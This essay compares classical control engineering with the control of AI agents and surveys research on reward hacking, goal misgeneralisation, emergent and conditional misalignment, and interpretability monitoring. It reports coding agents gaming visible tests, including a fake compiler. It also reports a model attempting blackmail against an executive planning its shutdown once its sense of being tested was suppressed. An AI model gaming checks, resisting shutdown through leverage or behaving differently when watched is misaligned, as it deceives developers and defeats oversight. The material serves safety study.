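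The theorem leaves out some regulators that work perfectly. Suppose the operator also has a button that turns the dial one full circle. When the dial is already at 0, he can choose at random between pressing the button and doing nothing, and still succeed every time without following a fixed table. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that the proof covers only regulators that are not "unnecessarily complex". The theorem also defines "good" as predictable, so an operator who always left the dial at 3 would count as a perfect regulator.

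Other critics object to the theorem's definitions and assumptions. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) reports complaints that Conant and Ashby defined "model" and "goodness" too loosely. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) finds the theorem of little immediate use for neural networks, partly because its premises are very unlikely to hold in real settings. One premise is that the regulator knows the system's state perfectly.

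Virgo and colleagues prove a different theorem that doesn't need this premise. They begin with a set of acceptable joint states of the controller and its environment. The controller is a good regulator if that set contains a group of joint states that the pair never leaves once inside. An observer can then treat each state of the controller as a belief that the environment is in one of the states paired with it in the group. The theorem shows that these beliefs change consistently as the controller receives information from its sensors.

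But the beliefs may be trivial. A doorstop holds a door open with only one state, so its "belief" about the door never changes, whereas a detective's beliefs change with every clue. Conant and Ashby concluded that anyone designing a regulator should first build a model, but Virgo and colleagues reject that advice.

How much a controller needs to know about a complex system depends on the goal. An operator can cut the power to a computer without knowing what program it is running, but getting that program to do a week of research as intended may require a good model of how it works. Whether a simple barrier is enough also depends on what it has to contain. A doorstop works because a door can't learn to get around it, whereas a barrier around an adaptive system has to hold against whatever the system might learn.

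### A thermostat, a reactor and two kinds of agent

An ordinary thermostat uses feedback, but it is passive from the household's point of view because it responds to a given temperature in the same way every day. A thermostat that learns when people are at home is mildly adaptive, so the same setting may heat the house at a different hour than it did last month.

A reactor can appear to adapt even though it is a passive system. Fission produces xenon-135, which absorbs neutrons strongly, and after a cut in power the xenon builds up for hours before it decays. The same control rod position can then have a different effect from the day before. In September 1944 a reactor at Hanford lost power within hours of starting up, and physicists needed a few days to identify xenon as the cause. The reactor was still passive, because xenon forms and decays according to fixed laws. Engineers had left xenon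 out of their description of the reactor's state and could now add it.

A language model with frozen weights is harder to classify. The weights are the numbers adjusted during training, and developers normally fix them before release. After that, the same text always gives the same probabilities for the next word, so the model itself is strictly passive, with the transcript of the conversation as its state. Yet it adapts within a conversation. It can often apply an invented code to a new message after seeing a few examples, and it can try another plan if somebody tells it that the first one failed.

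The operator of a language model with frozen weights has advantages that no boiler inspector had, because he can read the whole transcript and restart the conversation from any point. But he cannot learn one rule for the model's behaviour and rely on it, because there are too many possible transcripts. If a model uses 50,000 different word pieces, there are about 10^47 possible passages of ten pieces, and nobody has a short formula that predicts the model's response to each. The model could also behave strategically even though its weights are frozen, since a transcript may contain signs of who is watching.

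An agent with lasting memory saves notes during one task and reads them during later ones. The notes are then part of θ, and the agent partly decides how they change, because it chooses what to write. Developers test the agent before release, when it has no notes yet. Operators can still read, copy or erase the notes, which nobody can do with an animal's memories. They lose much of this advantage if the developer also retrains the weights on the agent's experience, because that spreads the changes over a huge number of values that people cannot read like notes.

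### The X-15's self-adjusting controller

Engineers have deliberately built adaptive machines, and one of them, an X-15 rocket aircraft, was involved in a fatal accident. NASA and the U.S. Air Force flew X-15s from 1959 to 1968, at up to 4,519 miles an hour and 354,200 feet. In dense air, a small movement of the tail surfaces turned the aircraft sharply, but at the top of its climb the same movement did almost nothing. Any fixed gain (the strength of the correction for a given error) would have been too weak or too strong for part of the flight.

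The third X-15 therefore carried a controller, Honeywell's MH-96, that adjusted its own gain. It compared how fast the aircraft was rotating with how fast the pilot wanted it to rotate, and moved the tail to reduce the difference. It raised the gain until the system began to oscillate slightly, then adjusted the gain to keep the oscillation below a set size. It was designed to find the limit of stability, which Maxwell had calculated for governors, and stay close to it.

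NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) reviews 65 flights with this controller. The aircraft responded in nearly the same way at almost all speeds and heights where its tail surfaces worked, and the designers did not need to know its aerodynamics accurately beforehand. But the pilot's commands could cause the controller to lower its gain at a bad moment. At other times the gain rose above the stable limit, and the aircraft's motions grew. The airframe was passive, but the pilot was flying it together with the controller, so the response to his stick depended partly on how he had recently moved it.

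On 15 November 1967 Major Michael Adams took this aircraft to about 265,000 feet. Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct the flight in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. One minute after launch, electrical arcing in an experiment disturbed the aircraft's systems, and warning lights came on. The nose began drifting to the right. The ground controller told Adams that he was in "real good shape", and 36 seconds later Adams reported a spin. The aircraft came out of the spin after three turns, upside down and diving. Seven seconds later the MH-96 began to oscillate, driving the tail surfaces back and forth as fast as they could move. The aircraft broke up 17 seconds after that, and Adams died.

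Barshi and colleagues conclude that the controller's oscillations destroyed the aircraft, although the controller did not start the accident. They also blame the untested experiment, a confusing display, and ground staff who did not abort the flight despite clear signs of trouble. The MH-96 was known to oscillate near its maximum gain, and in thin air it raised the gain to that maximum. A gain that suits thin air is dangerously high in the thicker air below. Adams could probably have prevented the oscillations by switching the controller off when he changed to manual control, but the evidence suggests that he forgot.

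*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the accident as the only aerospace flight accident to have killed the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control. The other two X-15s, which had no such controller, made 134 flights without a death. That comparison is weak evidence against adaptive control, because if all three aircraft had been equally dangerous, the one fatal accident would still have happened to the adaptive one about a third of the time. The sequence of events is better evidence, because it shows that the controller tore the aircraft apart just after it had come out of a spin.

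### Rohrs's findings and robust adaptive control

Early adaptive controllers used rules that seemed sensible but did not guarantee stability. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) describes the "MIT rule" of 1958, which keeps adjusting a controller's parameter in whichever direction reduces the error. Engineers found that this could make a system unstable, especially when there was a delay between measuring the error and adjusting the parameter.

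From the mid-1960s they designed the rule and the proof of stability together. Suppose a machine follows x′ = ax + u, where *a* is a constant that nobody knows, and the goal is to bring *x* to zero. Let the controller apply u = −θx and raise its gain by θ′ = x². Now define a measure of the total error:

V = x²/2 + (θ − a − 1)²/2

Its rate of change is

V′ = (a − θ)x² + (θ − a − 1)x² = −x²

*V* therefore never grows, and it keeps shrinking until *x* reaches zero, whatever the value of *a*. Such a measure is called a Lyapunov function, after the Russian mathematician who introduced the method. The controller succeeds without determining *a*, so it is another good regulator with a very poor model.

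The proof assumes that the equation is complete. If a steady outside force also pushes on the machine, *x* never reaches zero, so θ keeps rising. The equation allows this, but real motors respond with a lag, and with that lag a high enough gain makes the machine hunt, as Jenkin's governor did. In 1982 Rohrs and colleagues showed that the adaptive rules then in use, including those with stability proofs, could fail because of such disturbances or fast behaviour that the engineer's equation left out.

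Engineers developed several remedies around the same time. A controller can stop adapting when the error is small, or keep θ within fixed bounds, a method called projection. It can also vary its commands enough for the results to reveal the unknown values. *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (2013) calculates how tight the bounds must be for one class of neglected behaviour, and shows that projection keeps Rohrs's own example under control. About 25 years passed between the MIT rule and the robust methods of the 1980s, not much less than the 33 years for steamboat boilers.

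In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program* (2008), Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky asked what a modern controller would have done for Adams. They simulated the aircraft as if the electrical fault had removed 80% of one tail surface's effectiveness. Their copy of the MH-96 lost control, while a modern adaptive controller recovered. They conclude that such controllers would have made all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights safe. That is too strong, because they had no flight-recorder data, the 80% loss was their own assumption, and a better controller would not have corrected a misleading display. Still, according to NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge*, an adaptive system planned for its Space Launch System rocket borrows concepts from the X-15.

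This is a success, but on an easier problem than controlling an AI agent. Annaswamy and Fradkov explain that the field generally assumes engineers know the form of *f* and lack only the values of some parameters. Robust methods allow for limited departures from that form. Nobody has an equation of this kind for a language model. Perrier (2025), in *Out of Control*, argues that AI researchers should use formal control theory anyway, because it can at least estimate how uncertain control is. But he acknowledges that the parts of an AI system that govern learning have very many dimensions and are only partly observable.

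In 1960 the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum pointed out that an adaptive controller has to probe an unknown system to learn about it, while being cautious enough to keep it stable. Too much probing can cause the failure the controller is meant to prevent, but a controller that is too cautious learns little. Companies face the same trade-off when they test agents on realistic tasks.

### Whether designers' limits are enough

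Narayanan and Kapoor would object to treating agents as a separate kind of thing. *AI is not normal technology* quotes their view of AI as "a tool that we can and should remain in control of". Their objection here would be that designers decide how much an agent can adapt. They choose whether its weights stay frozen, how long its notes last and which tools it can use, and they can reset it.

The forum critic replies that AI is the first technology able to act on the world with a mind of its own, and that it may decide what needs doing with little human input. This describes what agents may be able to do, but it doesn't show that designers' limits will fail. A better reply is that the X-15's controller could destroy the aircraft even at gains within the limits Honeywell's designers had set. A limit on how a system may change protects people only if somebody has worked out that every permitted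 change is safe. Engineers can do that calculation for a simple machine with one unknown parameter, but not for a language model.

Limits on what an agent can reach are more useful because they don't depend on predicting what it will learn. An agent without a network connection cannot attack another company's computers unless the barrier fails, as it did in the Hugging Face incident. Developers also have a commercial reason to loosen these limits, since memory and access to tools make agents more useful to customers.

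The objection is still right that adaptation is partly a design choice, so *q* can differ between agents. A model with frozen weights, no lasting notes and a few simple tools should have a higher *q* than an agent that remembers months of work and can write and run its own programs.

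## Behaviour that is trained rather than designed

Freezing a model's weights stops its behaviour from drifting, but nobody specified that behaviour. An engineer who wants a safety valve to open at 110 pounds per square inch can calculate how strong a spring it needs. If the opening has an area of two square inches, steam at that pressure pushes up with a force of 220 pounds, so the spring must hold the valve shut with 220 pounds of force. If the valve opens too early, the engineer knows to check the spring.

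A developer who trains a language model has no such part to look at. Training starts from a measure of error on a set of examples, called the loss, and repeatedly changes the weights in the direction that lowers it:

new θ = θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ is the list of weights, *L* is the loss, ∇*L* points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η sets the size of each step. The loss depends only on measured behaviour, so the developer gets whatever internal process happens to score well.

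Many processes can score equally well in training. Suppose the training examples require an output of 0 for an input of 0, 1 for 1, and 2 for 2. Both y = x and y = x + x(x − 1)(x − 2) fit these examples perfectly, but for an input of 10, the first rule gives 10 and the second gives 730. No test on the three training inputs can distinguish the two rules. Training methods favour some rules over others, but developers cannot reliably predict which one a large network will learn.

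Reading the training data may not help either. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers made a model misbehave and then had it write sequences of numbers. They threw out every sequence containing a number with bad associations, such as 666. Training a second model on the remaining sequences could still make it misbehave.

### Passing the tests without doing the job

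Coding agents write more code than anybody can read, so developers mostly judge it by automatic tests. An agent can pass those tests without producing what the developer wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the company Weco AI, measured how often coding agents do this on 30 tasks, ranging from a small file parser to the core of an operating system.

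Zhao and colleagues gave each agent a written specification and visible tests that each checked one feature. They kept back a second set of tests that combined the same features in ways the specification required. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group results, while a hidden test would do both in a single query. The researchers subtracted the hidden pass rate from the visible pass rate, so an agent that passes 98% of the visible tests and 53% of the hidden ones has a gap of 45 points.

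The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points. Longer programs had larger gaps. In the worst tenth of runs, the gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program length, although length explained only about a fifth of the variation. One agent was supposed to write a compiler but produced 2,900 lines of code that recognised the visible test inputs and returned memorised answers.

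Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking. This probably overstates the amount of reward hacking, because a programmer who builds each feature honestly but fails to make them work together also leaves a gap. The fake compiler is a clearer case, because it could never have compiled a new program. But a developer who relies on the visible tests is misled either way. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), an investigation independent of the AI vendors, found that on hard problems leading coding models tend to obtain the answer instead of working it out.

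### The right reward and the wrong goal

A developer can reward exactly the right thing and still get an agent that pursues something else. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character dodges obstacles to reach a coin. They used reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries actions and training strengthens those that lead to reward. Reaching the coin earned 10 points, and nothing else earned any. In every training level, the coin was at the right-hand end.

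They then put the coin in random places. The agent still ran and jumped competently, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the right-hand end. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward throughout training, just as the two formulas above fit the same three examples. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. They think it may be more dangerous than ordinary incompetence, because the agent can still use its skills to pursue the wrong goal.

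A test score can make the fault look like partial success, because a character heading right often runs into the coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a repeat of the experiment in which the agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%.

The fault was easy to fix. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent did much better. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. Fixing the same kind of fault in a maze game took far more variation. An agent trained to find cheese in the top right corner kept heading for the corner until the cheese had appeared across quite a large area during training.

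These repairs worked because the researchers knew which coincidence to break. Such coincidences can be hard to foresee even in a simple game. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, although its training reward was equally consistent with seeking the colour or the shape. A language model's training data contains an enormous number of such coincidences, and nobody has a list of them.

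### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that training a model to write insecure code could make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, a fault that few people would have thought to test for. They fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with code, each with an answer that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. When they then asked the model about other subjects, it sometimes praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice or recommended violence as a way to make quick money, although none of this was in the new training data. They called the effect emergent misalignment.

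The comparisons suggested that the apparent intention behind the code mattered. Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and in these tests neither did fine-tuning on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching purposes.

The best-known rate of misbehaviour, 20%, comes from eight questions that Betley's team picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions the team registered in advance, the rate was 6%. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points to this difference as a sign of selection. The lower figure is the better guide to how often the model misbehaved, though it too depends on which questions were asked.

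Other researchers soon produced the effect in different ways. In an OpenAI study, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced it by training models on bad advice about health, law and car maintenance, and by using reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurd advice. Training a model to cheat on real coding tasks did not make it broadly misaligned, but did make it more likely to deceive people and sabotage oversight. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested whether better pretraining data would prevent the effect, but the effect appeared in all four models, including those that had behaved best beforehand.

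But the effect is far from universal. Schreiber and Goldstein, at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, reproduced it in GPT-4o, then used insecure code to train 12 models whose weights anyone can download. They trained each model twice, from different random starting points. Only two became misaligned both times, and both have more than 200 billion weights.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, found no clear link with size. They work at ETH Zürich and tested eight models on 13 sets of training data. The two findings are compatible, because Schreiber and Goldstein's link depends on the very large models, and the largest that Domingues and colleagues tested has 70 billion weights. After training on insecure code, their eight models had an average misalignment rate of zero on Betley's eight questions. But Domingues and colleagues also measured eight kinds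 of bad behaviour separately, each as

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

On this scale, insecure code produced a shift of 0.18 in discrimination, which the eight original questions did not detect at all. If 20% of a model's answers had been discriminatory before, a shift of that size would raise the figure to about 34%.

Emergent misalignment is a problem for control even at low rates, because nobody could have calculated it from the training data. An engineer who fits a thinner boiler plate, by contrast, can calculate how much weaker the boiler will be and has no reason to expect changes in unrelated parts, such as the whistle.

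### What a clean test result covers

A boiler that passed the steamboat inspectors' cold-water test at 165 pounds per square inch would also have held at any lower pressure that day. The inspectors could skip tests at lower pressures because they knew how stress in the boiler depended on pressure.

Nobody has such a law for a language model's answers, even to similar questions. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish dishes and contained poison. The model never gave a misaligned answer when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, but it gave one 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip. A tester who had not seen the recipes would have no reason to test prompts about fishing.

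Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations in various proportions. When the question resembled the code, more insecure code meant more misalignment on average. For some questions, however, misalignment peaked at an intermediate proportion and then fell, so testing only the lowest and highest proportions would have missed the worst case.

Without a law, developers have to rely on statistics. If an agent passes all of *n* tests drawn at random from the situations it will meet in use, its true failure rate is probably below 3/n (with 95% confidence). So 3,000 clean tests support a rate below one in 1,000, which could still mean up to 1,000 failures in a million tasks. Showing that an agent takes fewer than one unauthorised action per million tasks would require about three million clean tests. The calculation fails if the tests do not resemble real use, which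 is hard to ensure because users can type anything.

Models with the same score can also have different kinds of fault. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on Betley's eight questions. In 68% of the pairs, the models differed by more than 0.20 in at least one kind of behaviour. The largest difference was most often in deception, which an operator would particularly want to know about.

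### Quick repairs and better models

Developers can at least correct a model quickly. Steamboat owners took years to fit better pumps across a fleet, but a developer can fine-tune a model, test it and try again at little cost. Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on 200 examples of good behaviour completely suppressed the misalignment caused by training it on insecure code.

Schreiber and Goldstein could often prevent misalignment by stopping training sooner. They saved copies of each model during training, which lasted about 40 steps. In one run, a DeepSeek model had learned 93% of the task by step 8, before it showed any significant misalignment. Of seven runs that ended in misalignment, five had an earlier copy that was still well behaved and had at least 90% of the skill. OpenAI does not give customers such copies of GPT-4o, so the researchers used much smaller training steps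 for that model. This kept 97.7% of the skill and removed 76.5% of the misalignment.

Training on reckless medical advice produced misalignment in all 12 models tested. Stopping the training early did not prevent this, because the misalignment appeared too soon. Some of it is hardly a side effect, since the training data consisted of unsafe advice and the test included questions about people's safety.

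Another method, inoculation prompting, adds to the training examples an instruction that makes the bad behaviour seem acceptable, so that training is less likely to make the model behave badly in general. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a result in which the method cut emergent misalignment in a small OpenAI model from about 20% to about 3%. According to Dubiński and colleagues, Anthropic has used it in training its production models.

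More capable models also seem to do more of what people ask. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, stronger models had smaller gaps between their scores on visible and hidden tests, although none had a gap of zero. The two newest models that Domingues and colleagues tested were the least affected by bad training data. Google's Gemma-4-31B shifted by an average of 0.079 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B by 0.001, compared with 0.565 for the worst of the eight models.

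Much of this good news needs qualifying. Domingues and colleagues suspect that Qwen's score reflects its unusual design, because their training method changed the attention mechanism in only 16 of its 64 layers. The model may have stayed well behaved because the bad training changed little of it. Gemma had a low average but a shift of 0.425 in deception. *EvilGenie* (2025), a test of reward hacking, found less of it in models that solved more problems but no significant trend over time. It could not rule out that models had switched to cheating on harder tasks, where *Coding or Cheating?* later found it.

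The quick repairs are also less certain than they look. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) seemed to repair a misaligned model with 40 examples of good financial advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when the researchers made the lengths similar, the quick repair largely disappeared. They tested only one model, so this does not overturn Wang and colleagues' result, but it is a reason to check whether answer length affected that result too.

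Dubiński and colleagues found a more serious problem. Mixing good data with bad, training on good data afterwards, and inoculation prompting could each produce models that passed the standard tests but misbehaved when a question resembled the bad training data. With 20% insecure code in the mix, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time in the standard test, but 22.3% of the time when the instructions asked for the answer in the form of code. With the same instructions, the newer GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 31.2% of the time. Even training on 10,000 good examples after the insecure code did not remove the problem.

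Early stopping may have the same weakness. Schreiber and Goldstein tested two early-stopped models with hostile prompts. One behaved about as well as a model trained on secure code, while the other behaved like the fully misaligned version. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) interprets this to mean that early stopping removed the misalignment in the first model but only suppressed it in the second.

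These repairs are still worth making. Dubiński and colleagues found that the repairs reduced misbehaviour even when a question contained the trigger, and a model that misbehaves only in rare circumstances is safer than one that misbehaves everywhere. But developers usually check a repair with the same kind of test that can miss the fault. Boiler owners could be more confident in a new pump because they could see water reaching the boiler.

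### Whether safety engineering transfers

Some researchers think AI developers should borrow more from engineers who build things that must not fail. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* quotes Joshua Achiam, whom it describes as OpenAI's head of mission alignment. In 2021 he wrote that practices from other engineering fields could make AI safe, and that rejecting them wholesale was "one of the dumbest mistakes" that very smart people had made. In 2022 he called for a specification, hundreds of pages long, of how AI should behave in each kind of use and what error rates are acceptable.

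*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) gives this view some support. It reviews 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and concludes that AI safety research is a natural extension of older safety engineering. Many of the papers deal with familiar problems such as noisy data, stability and keeping a system within limits. This shows that the two fields share problems, but not that the older methods solve them for AI agents. The review covers only work published by November 2023, before companies used agents widely.

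Steven Byrnes, who wrote the essay, is a physicist who spent several years at an engineering firm where colleagues built missile guidance systems and a sensor for a probe to the sun's outer atmosphere. He explains that these engineers first establish exactly what a device must do and in what conditions. They then model how each component's tolerance affects the performance of the whole. They compare test measurements with those models, and a mismatch reveals something they overlooked. This is how the solar sensor could work the first time, even though nobody could test it in the sun's atmosphere beforehand.

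Byrnes thinks these practices are necessary for very advanced AI, but he also thinks nobody knows how to apply them. Engineers can specify how often a sensor must report a quantity and how much noise is acceptable, but an AI that founds and runs a company has no such specification, because it is valuable for finding things to do that nobody had thought of. Byrnes argues that a list of things the AI must not do wouldn't be enough, because a capable AI would find loopholes in the letter of any list. If developers could make it follow the spirit, the single rule "Don't do bad things" would be all they needed.

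Readers of the essay fairly objected that AI companies already write long specifications for their chatbots and that current models seem relatively easy to align this way. Another reader suggested making a model 99.99% reliable at a narrow task. Byrnes answered that a car can be that reliable on a warm, dry indoor track and still fail at speed in cold rain. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes a similar distinction between "tame" problems, such as making current AIs follow instructions, and "wicked" ones, such as steering a population of rapidly changing AIs. Achiam's proposal is more plausible for tame problems. For example, somebody could write a useful specification for an agent that processes refunds.

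However, the experiments suggest that even a complete specification would not be enough. Zhao and colleagues' agents had one for every task and still failed many of the hidden tests. Langosco and colleagues specified the reward for CoinRun exactly and got an agent that ran past the coin. Engineers in other fields can trace each requirement to the parts that meet it, but even with Achiam's hundreds of pages, developers could not trace requirements to a network's weights.

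One commenter recommended the methods of Nancy Leveson, the safety engineer who compared software with boilers. These methods start by identifying the outcomes people want to avoid and the conditions that could lead to them. They transfer well to limits outside the model, such as cutting an agent's network connection. To use them on the model itself, developers would need to know which internal conditions lead to bad behaviour and have a way to detect them.

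## Control when the inside of the system cannot be read

An engineer can detect a dangerous condition inside a machine only if some measurement depends on that condition. In 1960 the engineer Rudolf Kalman made this requirement exact. He called a system observable if someone who knows its equations and inputs can work out its whole internal state from its outputs over some period.

Take a boiler with two changing quantities. The pressure, *x*, falls as heat escapes and rises with the heat of the fire, *u*. Corrosion damage to the wall, *z*, grows slowly. In arbitrary units,

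x′ = −x + u

z′ = 0.1z

The only instrument is a pressure gauge, which measures *x*. Suppose the fire is out, so *u* = 0, and the gauge reads 4. After one unit of time it will read about 1.5, and after two about 0.5. The readings are the same whether the damage *z* started at 0 or at 1, because *z* does not appear in the equation for *x*. After ten units, damage that started at 1 has grown to 2.7, and the gauge still reads what it would on an undamaged boiler. Neither more frequent readings nor a more accurate gauge would reveal the damage.

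Now let *z* be a leak, which lowers the pressure:

x′ = −x − z + u

Rearranging gives z = u − x − x′. If the fire is out, and the gauge reads 4 and is falling at a rate of 5, the leak must be 0 − 4 + 5 = 1. The engineer has no instrument that measures the leak but can calculate it from its effect on the pressure.

Both systems are linear, so Kalman's test can tell them apart without solving their equations. The test compares two rows of numbers. The first row lists how much *x* and *z* each contribute to the measurement, which is (1, 0) for both systems. The second lists how much they contribute to the measurement's rate of change, which is (−1, 0) for corrosion and (−1, −1) for the leak. A system with two variables is observable if neither row is a multiple of the other, so the leaking boiler passes and the corroding one fails.

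An engineer with a corroding boiler can add another instrument or make the damage affect something he can already see. The steamboat inspectors took the second approach with their cold-water test, in which the extra pressure could make a thin wall give way.

### Instruments and Three Mile Island

Early engineers could see very little of what happened inside their machines. In 1796 John Southern, an assistant to James Watt, added a pencil and a moving sheet to an instrument that measured the pressure inside an engine's cylinder. The pencil drew the pressure at each point of the piston's stroke, so an engineer could see that a valve was opening late instead of guessing from the engine's behaviour. Glass water gauges later let steamboat crews see the water level in their boilers, and neutron counters let Fermi see how close his pile was to sustaining a reaction. Much of the improvement in control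 therefore came from better instruments.

An instrument can also mislead the people who rely on it. On 28 March 1979, pumps supplying water to the steam generators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania stopped. Pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve opened as designed. When the pressure fell again, the control system signaled the valve to close and a light in the control room went out, but the valve had stuck open. The light showed only which signal the system had sent, so the crew believed the valve was shut while cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours.

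The crew also had no direct measurement of the water level in the core. They relied on a gauge for the level in a connected tank, which rose even as the core was losing water. They had been trained not to let that tank fill completely, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted.

The crew could still measure other things that the valve's position affected, such as the temperature of the pipe beyond it. But the valve had been leaking before the accident, so they expected the pipe to be hot and misread the temperature. Afterwards, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission required plants to install direct indicators of relief valve position and better instruments for detecting a core that was short of cooling water.

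### Numbers without labels

The developers of a language model have far more complete measurements than that crew had. They can copy every weight and every intermediate number in the model's calculations, so nothing is hidden in Kalman's strict sense. Perrier calls such systems only partly observable, which is right in a looser sense. An operator wants to know whether an agent has noticed a mistake and is about to hide it, and nobody has a table that converts the numbers into such facts.

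Perrier suggests borrowing estimation methods such as the Kalman filter, which combines noisy measurements with an equation for how the state changes. The leak calculation also needed such an equation, but there is none for an agent's intentions.

Interpretability is the study of what the numbers inside a model mean. As a language model processes text, it keeps a long list of numbers, called an activation, for each piece of a word. Each layer of the network reads and updates this list. Researchers usually look for concepts in combinations of many numbers, called directions, rather than in single numbers.

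*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), a paper from Anthropic, compares several ways to find these directions. A probe is a simple formula trained to predict one fact from the activations, such as whether the text is in French. It takes little compute, but it finds only what a researcher thought to look for, and it may pick up information in the activations that the model never uses. Sparse autoencoders learn a large dictionary of directions without being given a list of concepts, but someone then has to work out what each direction means. Other methods describe an activation in whole sentences, but they take more compute, and the descriptions may be partly invented.

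A researcher who thinks he has found a model's direction for "spider" can test this by changing the direction. If the model's answer changes as it would for a different animal, the model was probably using that direction. Like the cold-water test, this makes a hidden quantity affect something visible.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues built a tool called the Jacobian lens. For each layer, they calculated how a tiny change in an activation, *h*, would change the activations in the model's final layer, both at the same point in the text and at later points. They averaged the result over 1,000 passages:

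J = average of ∂h(final)/∂h

Multiplying an activation by *J* and then applying the model's last step for turning activations into words gives a ranked list of words the model is inclined to write, now or later. The averaging removes effects specific to one passage.

In one test, the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers when the model was given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with a hidden middle step, swaps like this produced the predicted answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

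A swap might succeed for the wrong reason if the direction for "spider" contained some of the direction for "8". But swapping the animal took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model worked out the animal first. The researchers also located the middle step by another method and split what they found into a part that the lens could read and a remainder. The readable part accounted for about 10% to 15% of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28% of trials, and in 6% when the researchers held the readable part fixed.

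The researchers then used the lens to look for bad behaviour. One model had learned to cheat on coding tasks. When they asked it for an ordinary program to check credit card numbers, the lens showed "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" at the first word of its reply, whereas for a normal model it showed words such as "code" and "request". The same difference appeared across 40 ordinary coding prompts. This is close to the kind of warning sign that Leveson's methods need, but the researchers already knew that the model cheated and had chosen which words to count. The lens showed no sign of the fault on prompts unrelated to coding.

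The lens also revealed signs, missed by an ordinary test, that Sonnet 4.5 represented a staged scenario as fictional. In the scenario, the model was an email assistant that learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the assistant down. The lens showed "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional". The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. If those runs are treated as random tests, that result would have supported a true rate below about 1.7%. The researchers then removed the directions for 28 words and word pieces connected with tests and fiction, and the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, or about 7%. In most of the altered runs, it still refused and gave ethical reasons.

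### What the lens misses

Gurnee and colleagues describe several limits of their method. The part of an activation that the lens can read accounts for at most 10% of its variation. In roughly the first third of the layers, the readings are mostly noise. The lens can name only concepts that match a single piece of the model's vocabulary. It lists these concepts without showing how they relate, so a reading of "spider", "legs" and "eight" might belong to many different thoughts.

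A more serious problem appeared when the researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. For that routine task, it evidently used a representation of the language that the swap did not change. The researchers warn that a bad habit might also become routine enough for the lens to miss, and they do not claim that monitoring with the lens would be sufficient.

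Anthropic invited outside researchers to respond, and their replies appear in Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. One of them, Neel Nanda, leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind. He replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model whose weights are public, so the result does not depend on Anthropic's models alone. He expects the lens to be useful for suggesting what an investigator should check. He also expects it to miss important things and to raise many false alarms, and would not be surprised if it gave no help in any particular investigation. (He adds that hardly any existing technique does better.)

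Nanda distinguishes methods that find a model's variables from methods that find how the model computes them. The lens finds variables, so it is more like a new gauge than an engineering drawing.

### Reading what a model writes to itself

A simpler instrument is the chain of thought, the reasoning that developers train many models to write out before they act or answer. A monitor, which may be a person or another model, can check this text for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI tested this with 13 evaluations in 24 settings and found that reading the reasoning was far more effective than watching outputs alone.

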